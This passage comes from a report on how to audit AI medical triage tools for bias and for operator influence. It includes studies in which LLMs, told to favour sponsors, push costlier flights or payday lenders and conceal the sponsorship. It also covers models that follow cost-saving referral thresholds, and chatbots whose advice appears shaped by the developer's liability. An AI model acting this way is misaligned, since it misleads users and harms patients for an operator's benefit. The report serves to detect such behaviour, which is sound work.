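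| Sent to the emergency department | Man, 25 | Woman, 25 | Man, 38 | Woman, 38 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.7% | 6.7% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 66.7% | 6.7% | 93.3% | 73.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 23.3% | 0% | 33.3% | 0% |

At 65 there was no difference between men and women in any model.

The models may have made different recommendations because they diagnosed the men and women differently. They often concluded that the young women had idiopathic intracranial hypertension, raised pressure in the skull without a tumour, which is several times more common in women of childbearing age than in men. Doctors usually manage it in outpatient clinics, and the models recommended an appointment. For the men, they more often mentioned a possible tumour and recommended the emergency department. But idiopathic intracranial hypertension can permanently damage sight, so Wong argues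 that both groups need urgent investigation.

Thirty runs are enough to rule out random variation within this case, but they don't show how often the problem occurs in other cases. A tester who had tried Claude only at age 38 would have found no bias. The answer format may exaggerate the gap. Models had to choose between the emergency department, a doctor's appointment and self-care, and many of the replies that recommended an appointment to a woman also called for urgent or prompt evaluation. Wong did not ask clinicians which recommendation was right.

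The same issue arises with heart attacks. For *Sex-based diagnostic bias in AI symptom checkers*, Khan and Paasche-Orlow (2026) entered cases into three public symptom checkers in March 2026, once as "John" and once as "Jane", both in their forties. Two of the cases described acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood supply to the heart that includes heart attacks. One involved the familiar chest pressure, and the other involved fatigue, jaw ache and back pain without chest pain, a pattern more common in women than in men.

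| | With chest pressure: John / Jane | Without chest pressure: John / Jane |
|---|---|---|
| Isabel, rank of heart attack | 1st / 3rd | 3rd / 1st |
| Docus AI, probability of the syndrome | High / High | High / Moderate |
| Ada, probability of heart attack | 5 in 10 / 4 in 10 | 6 in 100 / 3 in 100 |

Not all of the differences disadvantaged Jane. Khan and Paasche-Orlow ran each case once and always entered John first, so some of the differences may be random or due to the order, and they call their findings exploratory. *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women's cardiovascular symptoms* tested GPT-4o on male and female versions of 50 real patients' notes, with about 100 runs of each version. Diagnostic accuracy differed significantly between the two versions in 11 of the 50. This evidence is firmer, but the model is old and the study tested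 diagnosis, not triage.

In a single run, Docus AI gave John and Jane different explanations. According to John's report, the syndrome can cause jaw and back pain "especially in males", while according to Jane's, the unusual pattern is typical of women. John's report called immediate medical attention crucial, and Jane's called prompt evaluation important. An auditor who had read only Jane's report would have found it sensible.

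Different probabilities for men and women may be correct, because the true risk may differ. Khan and Paasche-Orlow argue that the advice should depend on the patient's absolute risk. Ada put the risk of a heart attack without chest pressure at 6% for John and 3% for Jane. With a threshold of 2%, both should go to hospital. An auditor should therefore first compare the advice given to men and women, then check whether the probabilities are accurate for each sex.

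Sometimes the disposition should differ as well. A 28-year-old woman who faints with pain low in her abdomen may be bleeding from a pregnancy outside the womb, and a system that treated her exactly like a man of the same age could miss it. Age changes the meaning of many symptoms, and ancestry affects the likelihood of some conditions, such as sickle cell disease. Before the test, clinicians should write down which cases the changed detail ought to make more or less urgent.

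### Why the Mount Sinai test found no effect

The Mount Sinai study of ChatGPT Health also varied race and gender, and neither had a significant effect. According to the figures in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026), the product under-triaged women in 17.0% of the urgent cases with a single correct answer and men in 14.3%. The percentages for race were the same as those for gender, with the higher one for Black patients.

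The estimate is too imprecise to show that the product treats everyone alike. The estimated odds of under-triage were 1.96 times as high for women as for men, but the 95% interval runs from 0.51 to 7.53, so the true odds for women could be anywhere from about half to more than seven times those for men.

The range is so wide because the comparison depends on very few patients. The 224 responses came from 14 written cases, and 28 of the 35 under-triage errors concerned the asthma patient. ChatGPT Health under-triaged that patient almost every time, so race and gender could make little difference. Bias is easiest to detect in borderline cases, where a small influence can change the answer.

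The study included 30 borderline cases, each with two acceptable answers. In these, the recommendation shifted in 13.3% of responses when someone else offered reassurance, compared with 3.3% without it. Race and gender changed the rate by at most 2.5 percentage points, so they probably didn't affect borderline cases as strongly as reassurance did. But the study can't rule out an effect the size of the one Young and Matthews found in DeepSeek, using more than 9,000 pairs.

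The two studies also used different measures. Young and Matthews recorded any change of level on a five-level scale, including changes between two defensible levels, while the Mount Sinai team counted under-triage on a four-level scale. The Mount Sinai prompts stated race only for Black patients, so the study compared them with patients whose race was unstated. The team ran each version once.

Sample size can matter more than who runs the test. Omar, Soffer and colleagues, another group that included Mount Sinai researchers, tested nine LLMs on 1,000 emergency cases with 32 demographic variations. Their paper, *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models*, drew on 1.7 million outputs, and Young and Matthews describe the result as pervasive bias.

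### Tone of voice

Patients differ in how they write as well as in who they are. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents an MIT-led benchmark that tests the effects of both. It contains 6,232 scenarios rewritten from 1,954 cases, which include Reddit posts, messages from cancer patients and exam questions. Some rewrites swap or remove the patient's gender. Others make the patient's words more emotional and colloquial ("colourful") or more hesitant and anxious.

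Ten physicians supplied 7,356 annotations, and five LLMs supplied about 226,000 responses. For each scenario, they answered three yes/no questions: whether the patient could manage at home, needed a visit, and needed a test or referral. An answer counted as correct if it matched the majority view of three physicians on the original version of the scenario.

Most of the LLMs recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did, and the rewrites tended to make this worse. A health service that introduced one of these models to reduce demand might end up with more visits and tests. But the models failed in different ways. When asked whether patients could manage at home, Qwen2.5-32B recommended less unnecessary care than several others, but under some rewrites it did much worse at recognising who needed care.

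GPT-4o was about as accurate as the physicians on the original cases (91.7% against 90.5%). When the patient wrote in colourful language, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 10.11 percentage points and Qwen's by 15.91. Changing the patient's gender affected both models less. MedGemma-27B, a medical model from Google, had the lowest accuracy on the original cases, but its accuracy never fell by more than 3.62 points.

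A rewrite might change the medical facts by accident, so Gourabathina and colleagues repeated the analysis using only cases in which the physicians' majority view had stayed the same. On average across the four kinds of rewrite, GPT-4o then lost 3.6 points, DeepSeek-R1-32B lost 14.2, and the physicians gained 0.8. The physicians' stability was expected because the cases were selected for it, so the models' losses are the informative part. GPT-4o's loss is small enough that the 10-point figure should be read alongside it.

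All five models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may handle tone better. A buyer can check this with little effort by having a few people rewrite 50 local cases in their own style, asking a clinician to confirm that the facts are unchanged, and running both versions through the model.

### Labels in the medical record

Staff sometimes take patients less seriously if they visit often or have a psychiatric history. UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026) describes a test of whether LLMs do the same. The researchers, led by the emergency physician Philip Jarrett, used records from Stanford and from the Boston hospital whose records Young and Matthews also used. They paired patients who had seemed equally ill on arrival, only one of whom later deteriorated, and asked three open-source LLMs which patient should be seen first. With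 neutral records, the models chose the one who later deteriorated much more often than chance.

The researchers then added 18 kinds of detail to the records and ran 221,556 comparisons, according to Alexander (2026), in *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first*. In the worst results among the models and hospitals, describing a patient as a frequent visitor turned the model's choice away from the patient who later deteriorated in 9.4% of comparisons, and adding a psychiatric history did so in 9.5%. Adding race, language or insurance status caused no consistent harm.

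Unlike in an ordinary paired test, the researchers knew which patients had deteriorated, so they could tell which of two conflicting answers was wrong.

The comparison of wordings is less convincing. Alexander reports that stigmatising phrases did more harm than neutral ones every time, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. But one pair compared the neutral "opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy" with the stigmatising "active IV drug use, heroin, last use today", which describe patients in different medical situations. A better test would keep the facts the same and change only the attitude, such as comparing "uses heroin, last use today" with "heroin abuser, last use today". Even so, recent heroin use is hardly a reason to give a sick patient lower priority.

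Evaluators should test more than race and gender, because a hospital that changed only those attributes in its tests might have approved a model that puts psychiatric patients at the back of the queue.

### Differences that a swap cannot create

A paired test changes one word and keeps the rest of the case the same, but real groups differ in many ways at once. If a man who speaks little English writes only "chest bad since morning", changing his stated nationality won't show how the system handles such a short message. A more useful test would give people with limited English the same scenario, ask them to describe it in their own words, and see what the system recommends.

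Medical records also differ in how complete they are. Suppose two men have the same chest pain and both have diabetes, but one has had the same doctor for ten years and the other has just moved to the country. The second man's diabetes isn't in his record, so a model that relies on the record will underestimate his risk. Swapping the men's ethnicity wouldn't change either risk estimate, so the model would pass the test despite this error.

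The American algorithm that ranked patients by cost would also have passed this test, because race was not among its inputs. It still underestimated Black patients' needs, because less money had been spent on them than on white patients with the same illnesses.

*Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons* (2025) describes training an LLM to imitate the triage decisions recorded at a French hospital, then swapping the patients' gender to see whether its decisions changed. They differed consistently between men and women. The researchers warn that these are patterns in the records, and that drawing conclusions about bedside care would first require further checks, such as having clinicians triage the cases again without knowing the original rating.

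To find such differences in a live system, an evaluator has to compare real patients, using clinicians' blind judgements of urgency to calculate the system's sensitivity for each group. Comparing overall referral rates is not enough, because one group may be more ill.

Comparing sensitivity between groups takes a lot of patients. An evaluator needs about 690 emergencies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 90% sensitivity in one and 85% in the other, which is roughly the gap at which Alamoudi and colleagues would start a review. If 2% of users have an emergency and the smaller group makes up a tenth of all users, that means 345,000 users. A national service can reach that number, but a single practice can't and should pool its results with others. Until pooled results are available, paired tests and rewritten cases are the best evidence a small buyer can get.

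### People who never finish the form

None of these tests includes patients who give up before the system recommends anything. Researchers in an Oxford-led ethnography followed 12 British general practices for about two years as more of their access moved online. Writing about that work in 2024, Dakin and colleagues used the term "digital candidacy" for what patients must do to establish, through a digital system, that they need care. A receptionist who knows that a caller never complains can make allowances for a vague description, which a form can't do.

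People may struggle even with software they find easy to use. In *Comparison of Two Symptom Checkers (Ada and Symptoma) in the Emergency Department*, 437 patients tried both products. Although 88% rated Ada easy or very easy to use, 26% asked the study staff for help with it. Patients at home would have had no staff to ask, and the people most daunted by the idea of a symptom checker had probably declined to take part.

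Unfinished forms can create a larger gap between groups than differences in the software's accuracy. For example, a tool might identify 90% of urgent cases among completed forms in every group. If 95% of younger patients with an urgent problem finish the form, the tool identifies about 86 out of 100. If only 60% of older patients with an urgent problem finish it, the tool identifies 54. Someone who checked only completed forms would find the same sensitivity in both groups and conclude that the tool was fair.

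The operator should count how many people in each group open the form, how many finish it, and at which question the others stop. It won't know the age or language of everyone who leaves early, but it often will if the app has a login. Many of those who stop will have phoned instead, which is fine if phoning works equally well. The evaluator can check this by comparing how long equally urgent patients waited by each route.

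Some will have done neither. A practice could have a nurse phone 50 people the day after they abandoned a form and ask what was wrong. If one of them needed urgent care, the practice has found a patient who would not have appeared in the system's own statistics.

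## Testing whether the operator's interests change the advice

A paired test can change something about the operator instead of something about the patient. If the man with the tight chest gets less urgent advice when his practice has run out of appointments, or when a different company insures him, nothing in his body explains the difference. This is one of four tests that look for the effect of an operator's interests:

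| Test | What the tester needs | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Change only the operator's stake and run the case again | A copy of the system with settings the tester can change | Whether the stake changes the stated urgency or the destination |
| Infer the referral threshold from the system's decisions | Probabilities and decisions for a few hundred cases | Whether the system follows the operator's published policy |
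| Compare what later happened to patients just below the threshold | Scores linked to health records | Whether some patients had to be sicker than others to get a referral |
| Compare recorded danger signs with the recommended action | The system's own case records | Whether the system gave mild advice although it had the decisive fact |

None of them reveals what anyone intended, and every signal they produce can have an innocent explanation.

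### Changing only the operator's stake

Some of the advice ought to change with the operator's circumstances, so the tester should write down in advance what may change and what may not:

| What the tester changes | What should stay the same | What may change |
|---|---|---|
| Number of free appointments | Stated urgency and safety-netting | The time and place offered |
| The patient's insurer | Stated urgency | The hospitals the plan covers and the likely bill |
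| Who owns the nearest clinic | Stated urgency and type of care | The clinic's name and address |
| Whether a sponsor is paying | The whole answer | A separate, labelled advertisement |

A test should count separately how urgently the system tells patients to seek care and where it sends them. A system could advise a patient to see a doctor today in both versions of a case, but mention the free walk-in centre only when the operator has no clinic of its own nearby.

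Anyone can enter a different insurer to see whether the advice changes, but changing the number of available appointments requires a test copy of the system, which only the operator or its supplier can provide. Outsiders can sometimes run a chatbot's underlying model through a developer interface, without the operator's instructions, and compare its answers with the chatbot's. A difference could come from anything the operator added, including safety filters, so the comparison can suggest what to investigate but can't show that the operator's interests caused the difference.

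### A full appointment book

In an invented example, an auditor runs 200 written requests through a general practice's triage tool twice, once with plenty of free appointments and once with none. The tool assigns the same urgency in both runs to 170 requests. With no free appointments, it assigns lower urgency to 24 requests and higher urgency to 6.

If the book had no effect, each of the 30 changes would be as likely to go up as down. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 24 to 6, in either direction, is

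p = 2 × [C(30,0) + C(30,1) + … + C(30,6)] / 2³⁰ ≈ 0.001

where C(30,k) is the number of ways to choose k cases out of 30. Chance alone would produce such a result about once in 700 audits.

As in any paired test, the auditor also has to allow for the tool's instability by running all 200 requests twice with the same appointment book. If about six urgency ratings rise and six fall between those runs, the six rises in the main test are probably noise, and so are about six of the 24 falls. That leaves about 18 patients in 200, or 9%, whose stated urgency fell because the practice was full.

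A bug could also cause this, such as one that assigns "routine" whenever the list of free appointments comes back empty. The auditor can check this by filling the appointment book gradually. Such a bug appears only when the last slot is taken, whereas a tool that uses capacity to judge urgency will probably start lowering its ratings earlier. The auditor should also read the 24 cases, since a change from "today" to "this week" matters much more than a change from two weeks to three.

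The example is realistic, since some AI triage tools do draw on capacity data, but it doesn't describe any particular product.

When a practice is full, some patients have to wait, and the rationing is honest if the tool gives them a longer wait without lowering their stated urgency. Suppose a woman with a kidney infection needs to see someone today. The tool could tell her so, explain that the practice has nothing until Thursday, and list the places that are open now. She may still wait too long, but she can try an urgent treatment centre, ring NHS 111, or ask the practice to reconsider. If the tool tells her that Thursday is soon enough, she has no reason to do any of this, and the next clinician to open her record will read that she was a routine case.

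A patient's place in a queue depends on how sick the other patients are, but advice to see a doctor within four hours is a claim about his own illness, which will not progress more slowly because other people are ill too. An operator therefore can't defend a lower urgency rating by saying that urgency is always relative. A practice might also worry about sending more patients to the emergency department, and frank advice probably will send some. The health service can weigh those extra visits if it knows about them, but a patient who is given a lower rating to prevent them doesn't know they were considered.

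### LLMs with instructions to favour a sponsor

Researchers have run tests like this on LLMs, mostly outside healthcare. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 23 models act as an assistant on a flight-booking site. The standing instructions encouraged, but did not require, the models to favour certain airlines that paid the site a commission. The researchers picked these airlines at random for each trial, so a model's preference for one brand could not explain the results. The models had to recommend either a sponsored flight or a non-sponsored one that cost little more than half as much.

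Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Among recent models, the rate ranged from 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus to 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, with Gemini 3 Pro at 37%. On average, the models recommended it to 64.1% of customers who seemed well off and 48.6% of those who seemed poor.

In a second experiment, the user asked to book a particular non-sponsored flight, and the models often brought up a sponsored alternative. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about either flight, but when a model raised the sponsored one, it failed to disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time on average. Customers would have had trouble noticing the sponsorship, and a patient who checked the facts in a similar answer would find no errors.

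Telling models to put the customer first made many of them less likely to recommend the sponsored flight, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini mostly became more likely to recommend it, often doing so more than 90% of the time. A buyer who adds "the patient's welfare comes first" to a chatbot's instructions should therefore test whether this improves the advice.

In a further experiment, the user was in financial trouble and the sponsors were payday lenders, which make short-term loans at very high interest. GPT-5.1 recommended these lenders 71% of the time, which gives little support to the hope that models are more careful when the user could come to harm.

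*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated these experiments with ten open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and two older OpenAI models. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight in 46.9% of trials and the OpenAI models in 53.0%. When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, the rates fell to 1.0% and zero. The models could evidently tell which flight was the better deal, so ignorance does not explain their earlier recommendations. A tester can ask a triage system for a table of every suitable service, with its price and opening hours, and see whether the recommendation changes.

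Their first attempt at the repeat also shows how easily such a test can go wrong. An LLM judge had only 64 tokens (words or parts of words) for each verdict and used them all on hidden reasoning, so the measured rate of sponsored recommendations was 4.7%, where the original study implied about 65%. In another experiment, the judge saw the models' private reasoning, which mentioned the sponsors, and counted this as disclosure to the customer, so the measured rate of concealment was 3%, compared with about 96% in the original. A supplier that made either mistake in good faith could have announced that its chatbot was almost free of sponsor influence. Someone should always read a sample of the replies, including those the judge marked as clean.

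An ordinary accuracy test is unlikely to reveal a sponsor's influence. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) reports that instructing LLMs to serve ads lowered their scores on some benchmarks by only about 2%.

None of these experiments tested a triage system that patients use, and there appear to be no published tests of deployed triage under a sponsor's or insurer's instructions. The drug-ad experiment is the closest in subject. In it, a labelled ad raised the share of responses choosing the advertised drug by about 13 percentage points. The flight results show that a mild instruction is enough to change what many models recommend. They are not estimates of how ads affect ChatGPT's answers, because OpenAI says it keeps the two separate, while these researchers put the sponsors into the model's instructions.

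### Working out the threshold from decisions

An operator that has published how many needless referrals it will accept for each missed emergency has also, by the threshold formula, published a threshold. A tester can check whether the system uses it. As Yamin and colleagues did, the tester collects the system's probabilities and its recommendations separately, then looks for the threshold that best reproduces the recommendations. One simple way is to fit the curve

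P(refer) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(p − t)))

where p is the stated probability and t is the threshold, the point at which the system refers half of the patients. The value of k shows how consistently it does so. If k is large, the system refers almost everyone above t and almost nobody below it. If k is small, its decisions are erratic and no threshold describes them well.

Suppose the published policy treats a missed emergency as 50 times as bad as a needless referral, which gives a threshold of about 2%. If the fitted threshold is 12%, the system behaves as if a missed emergency were only about seven times as bad, and the operator should explain the discrepancy. The tester can also fit the curve separately for each insurer, or for times when appointment books are full and times when they are empty.

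This test compares the system's decisions with its own probabilities, so it doesn't need a panel of physicians. Adding a reference standard shows whether a missed emergency came from poor detection or from the threshold for action. A system that gives a real emergency a probability of 1% has failed to detect it, whereas one that gives it 40% and still recommends waiting has detected it but applied a threshold that few patients would accept.

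Yamin and colleagues told models how to weigh missed emergencies against needless referrals, and some of the ratios were ones an operator might choose to save money. The most extreme of these treated a missed emergency as only a hundredth as serious as a needless referral. If a needless referral counts as ten times worse than a missed emergency, the threshold is 10/11, so the model should send patients to hospital only if their chance of an emergency is above 91%.

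GPT-5.4 also followed most of these money-saving ratios closely. The Claude models responded more weakly, which protects patients from a stingy operator but also made the models underreact to instructions to be extremely careful.

One ordinary sentence can therefore make a capable model a strict gatekeeper without reducing its medical knowledge. This is the closest thing to a published test of a cost-saving instruction in triage, but it used written cases, and the instructions mentioned how serious each error was, with no budget or insurer behind them.

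Without any instructions, the models leaned moderately or strongly towards safety, unlike ChatGPT Health in the Mount Sinai test. The evidence is too weak to conclude that OpenAI instructed ChatGPT Health to reduce visits. A high threshold alone cannot explain all the emergencies it missed, and OpenAI has no care budget, so fewer visits would not save it money.

The method assumes that the operator's instructions haven't also changed the stated probabilities. If an instruction lowers both the probabilities and the referral rate, the fitted threshold will look normal. The tester should therefore collect the probabilities with and without the operator's instructions.

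### Patients just below the threshold

To learn how the system has treated real patients, which test cases cannot show, the tester can find out how many of those who scored just below the referral threshold turned out to be seriously ill. If the system applies one accurate rule to everyone, the proportion should be about the same for every group and site, and on busy and quiet days. If 4% of uninsured patients just below the threshold were seriously ill, compared with 2% of insured ones, the uninsured had to be sicker to get a referral.

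Comparing all the patients the system kept out of hospital would be misleading. A clinic near a university sees many healthy young people with colds, so few of the patients it sends home will be seriously ill, however high its threshold for hospital referral is. Restricting the comparison to a narrow band of scores avoids most of this problem but requires many patients. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 2% and 4%, the tester needs about 1,140 patients from each group within the band.

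The result also depends on which outcome the test uses. If insured patients get more tests, their records will contain more diagnoses, and uninsured patients will look healthier than they are. Deaths and emergency admissions to any hospital are safer measures than diagnoses made in the operator's own clinics.

Comparing busy and quiet days is useful because people don't fall ill according to the number of free appointments. But a winter virus can both fill a practice and make its patients sicker, so the tester should compare days within the same few weeks. Patients may also do worse on a busy day because all their care was slower, so in this comparison the tester should count only illnesses that were already present when the patient asked for help, not complications that developed during the wait.

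If patients just below the threshold are sicker on busy days, the operator may have openly raised the threshold, which can be legitimate. But if the logged threshold did not change, capacity has probably affected the score itself.

A simulation illustrates why an evaluator should check how complex patients are treated even when the operator's performance figures are good. *Healthcare Mechanisms from Policy-as-Code Search under Strategic Provider Response* (2026) models how healthcare providers respond to different mixes of financial and quality incentives. When the two were balanced, the visible measures improved, but providers delayed care for more complex patients, whose delay score was 0.290 compared with 0.010 for simpler ones. Measured performance was negatively correlated with patients' true health (−0.659), and larger bonuses made this worse. Because the simulated providers' behavior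 followed from the researchers' assumptions, the result is a reason to check real providers but not evidence that they behave this way.

### How an algorithm that predicted cost understated illness

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) revealed the best-known case of a proxy objective in healthcare by comparing patients with the same risk score. The study examined commercial software that American health systems used to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional primary care appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this kind scored about 200 million people a year. The decision concerned long-term support rather than urgency, but it worked like triage. At the hospital studied, patients above the 97th percentile of the risk score qualified automatically, and doctors considered those above the 55th.

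The researchers had data that auditors seldom get: the algorithm's inputs, its scores, the outcome it was trained to predict, and the patients' later health. The data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients between 2013 and 2015. At the 97th percentile of the algorithm's scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for white patients. At the same score, Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

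The researchers then compared the scores with the cost of each patient's care, which the developers had trained the algorithm to predict. By that standard, the algorithm was close to unbiased. Among patients with a median score, care in the following year cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. An evaluator who used the operator's own target as the reference standard would have approved the software. The fault was in the target, because Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses.

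Obermeyer and colleagues measured the consequences by simulating a fairer selection. They replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients from below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients who qualified automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

This established that the scores understated Black patients' needs, but not that the choice of target was to blame. So the researchers trained three new algorithms in the same way on the same data and changed only the outcome to predict:

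| Outcome the algorithm predicted | Black patients in the top 3% of scores | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of active chronic illnesses in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group. It also made the algorithm worse at finding expensive patients, so an operator interested only in cost would have had a reason to keep predicting it.

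Human review did little to correct the score's bias. Of the patients whom doctors enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random among those with similar scores would have made that share 18.3%, and picking those with the worst predicted health would have made it 26.9%. An operator that relies on clinicians to catch a biased score should therefore measure how often they do.

After the study, the manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the findings. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then tried a target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

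The manufacturer's cooperation makes it unlikely that anyone had set out to harm Black patients. Cost was the usual prediction target in the industry, and a reasonable one for a programme partly meant to save money. The algorithm was still misaligned in the sense used here, because the fault came from what the developers had built it to predict. More cost data would have made its cost predictions more accurate without narrowing the gap in health.

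*A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* later turned this lesson into a routine check of whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. This check takes judgement, and *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* notes that researchers have not agreed on a quantitative method for routinely checking deployed models for bias.

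An auditor of a triage system can follow the same steps. Clinicians judge how urgent each case was without seeing the system's rating, and the auditor compares groups of patients given the same rating. If one group's cases were more urgent, the auditor asks the developer to retrain the model on another outcome, such as "needed hospital treatment" instead of "was admitted", and checks whether the gap shrinks.

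### Danger signs and the recommended action

The cheapest of the four tests uses the system's records. A few clinicians list danger signs and the least urgent action they would accept for each, such as an ambulance for chest pain that has spread to the arm. The auditor then searches the records for cases in which the system logged one of these signs but recommended something less urgent.

ChatGPT Health's advice to the asthma patient was a mismatch of this kind. Missing information can't explain such a mismatch, but the cause is still uncertain. An LLM's written explanation may have little to do with how it reached its answer, and the required form of the answer can change the recommendation.

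An auditor can check whether mismatches are more common when they benefit the operator. Suppose the auditor finds 40 mismatches among 1,000 records with a danger sign, 500 from days with free appointments and 500 from days when the clinic was full. If each group contains 20 mismatches, the system is probably just unreliable. If 31 come from the full days and nine from the others, chance alone would produce a split that uneven in fewer than one in a thousand audits. If the operator earns money from visits, the auditor should look for the opposite mismatch, in which the system recommends an urgent visit to the operator's clinic but has recorded nothing to justify it.

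Developers could tune the system to leave danger signs out of its records, which would improve its result on this test without helping anyone. The auditor should therefore check a sample of records against the original conversations.

### Error, liability, scarcity or interest

A signal in any of these tests could have several causes, and they predict different patterns:

| Explanation | Pattern to expect | Evidence that would support it |
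|---|---|---|
| Error | Mistakes follow hard cases or missing facts, whatever the operator stands to gain | Better data reduce the mistakes, and hiding the operator's stake from the system doesn't |
| Caution over liability | Advice leans towards whatever is easiest to defend in court, whoever pays | The same lean appears in products whose operators have opposite financial interests |
| Real scarcity | The threshold rises for everyone when places run out and falls again afterwards | Changes match the log of free beds or appointments, and each patient's stated urgency stays the same |
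| The operator's interest | Advice changes with the stake, even when there is no shortage | The lean reverses when the payment arrangement reverses |

Advice shaped by concern about liability can easily be mistaken for advice shaped by a sales motive. *Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised experiment covering more than 10,000 outpatient visits at a large public hospital in China, in which some patients got access to an LLM chatbot before their appointment. The chatbot added a caution in 87.6% of cases where it mentioned antibiotics, but recommended diagnostic tests without reservation in 94.5% of cases where it mentioned them.

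Only 17% of patients with access used the chatbot, but its effect was visible across the whole group. The share of patients who received a prescription fell 4.6 percentage points from 87%, and the share who had a diagnostic test rose 2.7 points from 23%. Total spending did not change. Someone who saw only the increase in tests might have suspected the hospital of using the chatbot to sell more of them.

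Chen and colleagues attribute the lean to the developers' fear of being sued. A developer takes a legal risk if its chatbot recommends a drug that harms someone, while the patient and the health system bear the cost of an unnecessary test. They note that OpenAI's guidelines at the time listed protecting the company from legal and reputational harm as one aim of its models' behaviour. Their explanation is plausible, but the experiment varied access to the chatbot, not the developer's liability. A careful doctor who couldn't examine the patient might also warn against antibiotics and suggest a test.

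A tester could distinguish between these two explanations by using cases where the advice that best protects the company is bad for the patient. For example, a young adult with an ordinary tension headache might ask about a brain scan. Recommending the scan protects the company if the headache has a rare cause, but most such patients would get expense, worry and perhaps radiation with no benefit. A chatbot tuned to serve the patient's interests should advise against the scan, while one tuned to avoid blame should recommend it.

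To separate the effect of liability from that of the operator's financial interest, the tester can run the same cases through versions of the same software set up for two operators with opposite financial stakes, such as an insurer and a hospital that charges for each visit. The tester should first give both versions the same local rules and services, since differences in these may explain part of any difference in advice. Fear of lawsuits should push both operators towards caution. If the insurer's version still tells patients to stay at home and the hospital's version tells them to come in, the tester can compare the two sets of instructions, thresholds and directories line by line to find the cause.

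The hardest case is an honest mistake that saves the operator money, because none of the four tests can distinguish it from a deliberate choice when it is first found. The operator's repair log may help. The auditor can compare how long the operator took to fix errors that cost it money with how long it took to fix similarly severe errors that saved it money. If the first kind took ten days and the second took six months, the operator's interests are affecting patients through delayed repairs, even if nobody made the original errors on purpose.

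## Monitoring outcomes after launch

An operator's repair log lists only the errors that somebody noticed. If the man with the tight chest takes an antacid as advised, collapses at home and ends up in a hospital run by another organisation, the operator's last record of him may be a chat that ended with self-care advice. The operator has to arrange before launch for someone to find out what happened to patients like him, because it may be impossible to trace them later.

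### How harmed patients drop out of the records

A complaint reaches the operator only if the patient or a relative realises that the advice was wrong, blames the software instead of bad luck, knows where to complain, and takes the trouble to do it. Staff then have to log it as a triage error. If, hypothetically, half of all cases got past each of these five steps, 100 harmed patients would produce about three logged complaints. Nobody knows the real fractions, so an operator can't estimate harm by multiplying its complaint count by some factor.

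Incident reports from staff have similar gaps, because a nurse who admits a patient may never learn that a chatbot had told the patient to wait, and the staff who run the chatbot may never hear about the admission. A rise in reports could also mean either more harm or better reporting.

Patients whom the system diverts from care are the hardest to trace. One example is PATCHS, an online request system that about 1,000 English general practices were using in 2024. Its optional AI add-on tells patients to contact emergency services if it rates their request as an emergency, and may offer self-help advice if it rates the request as routine. Patients who accept the advice can cancel the request. It then goes into a separate "cancelled" folder, which staff can open if they wish, according to the University of Manchester's *Evaluating the Impact of Artificial Intelligence Triage in Online Consultations*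 (2024), the protocol for a trial of the add-on. The folder does not show whether these patients recovered or died.

Follow-up phone calls undercount missed emergencies because the sickest patients are the least likely to answer. Suppose about 18 of 4,600 people sent to self-care (0.4%) had a missed emergency. If the operator reaches 80% of the whole group but only half of those 18, it will find nine missed emergencies among 3,680 people, or about 0.25%.

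The better method is to link every recommendation to later emergency visits, admissions and deaths, wherever they happened. For each recommendation, the operator stores the time, the stated urgency, the destination and the software version, along with an identifier that a health service or insurer can match to its own records. Clinicians then review the cases of patients who were told to stay at home but were admitted or died within, say, seven days, and judge whether the emergency was already present at triage. Detecting missed cancers requires following patients for a year or more.

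Linkage finds bad outcomes, but some patients recover despite bad advice. Clinicians should therefore also review a random sample of self-care cases without knowing how they ended, because a reviewer who knows that a patient died tends to see too many warning signs.

### From silent running to full launch

Before any patient depends on a system, the operator can run it silently on real requests, hiding its recommendations from staff, who carry on as before. Clinicians then examine cases where the system and the staff disagreed, using linked records to see what happened to those patients. This tests the software on the requests the service gets, including their local spelling mistakes and missing details.

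During a silent run, a clinician outside the triage team should check the most serious disagreements between the system and staff on the day they occur. For example, if the system flags a possible heart attack in a request that staff marked as routine, it would be wrong to file the disagreement for later analysis.

Silent running, in which the system makes recommendations that nobody sees, works well for software that reads forms or hospital records. It is much less informative for a chatbot, because patients have to answer the chatbot's questions. It also can't show how people react to the advice, which the operator can learn by launching in stages. At first, staff at a few sites see each recommendation but make every decision themselves. The system can then direct some patients without review, starting with those it sends somewhere a professional might still catch a mistake, such as a pharmacy.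 Recommending self-care without review should come last, because no professional sees those patients afterwards.

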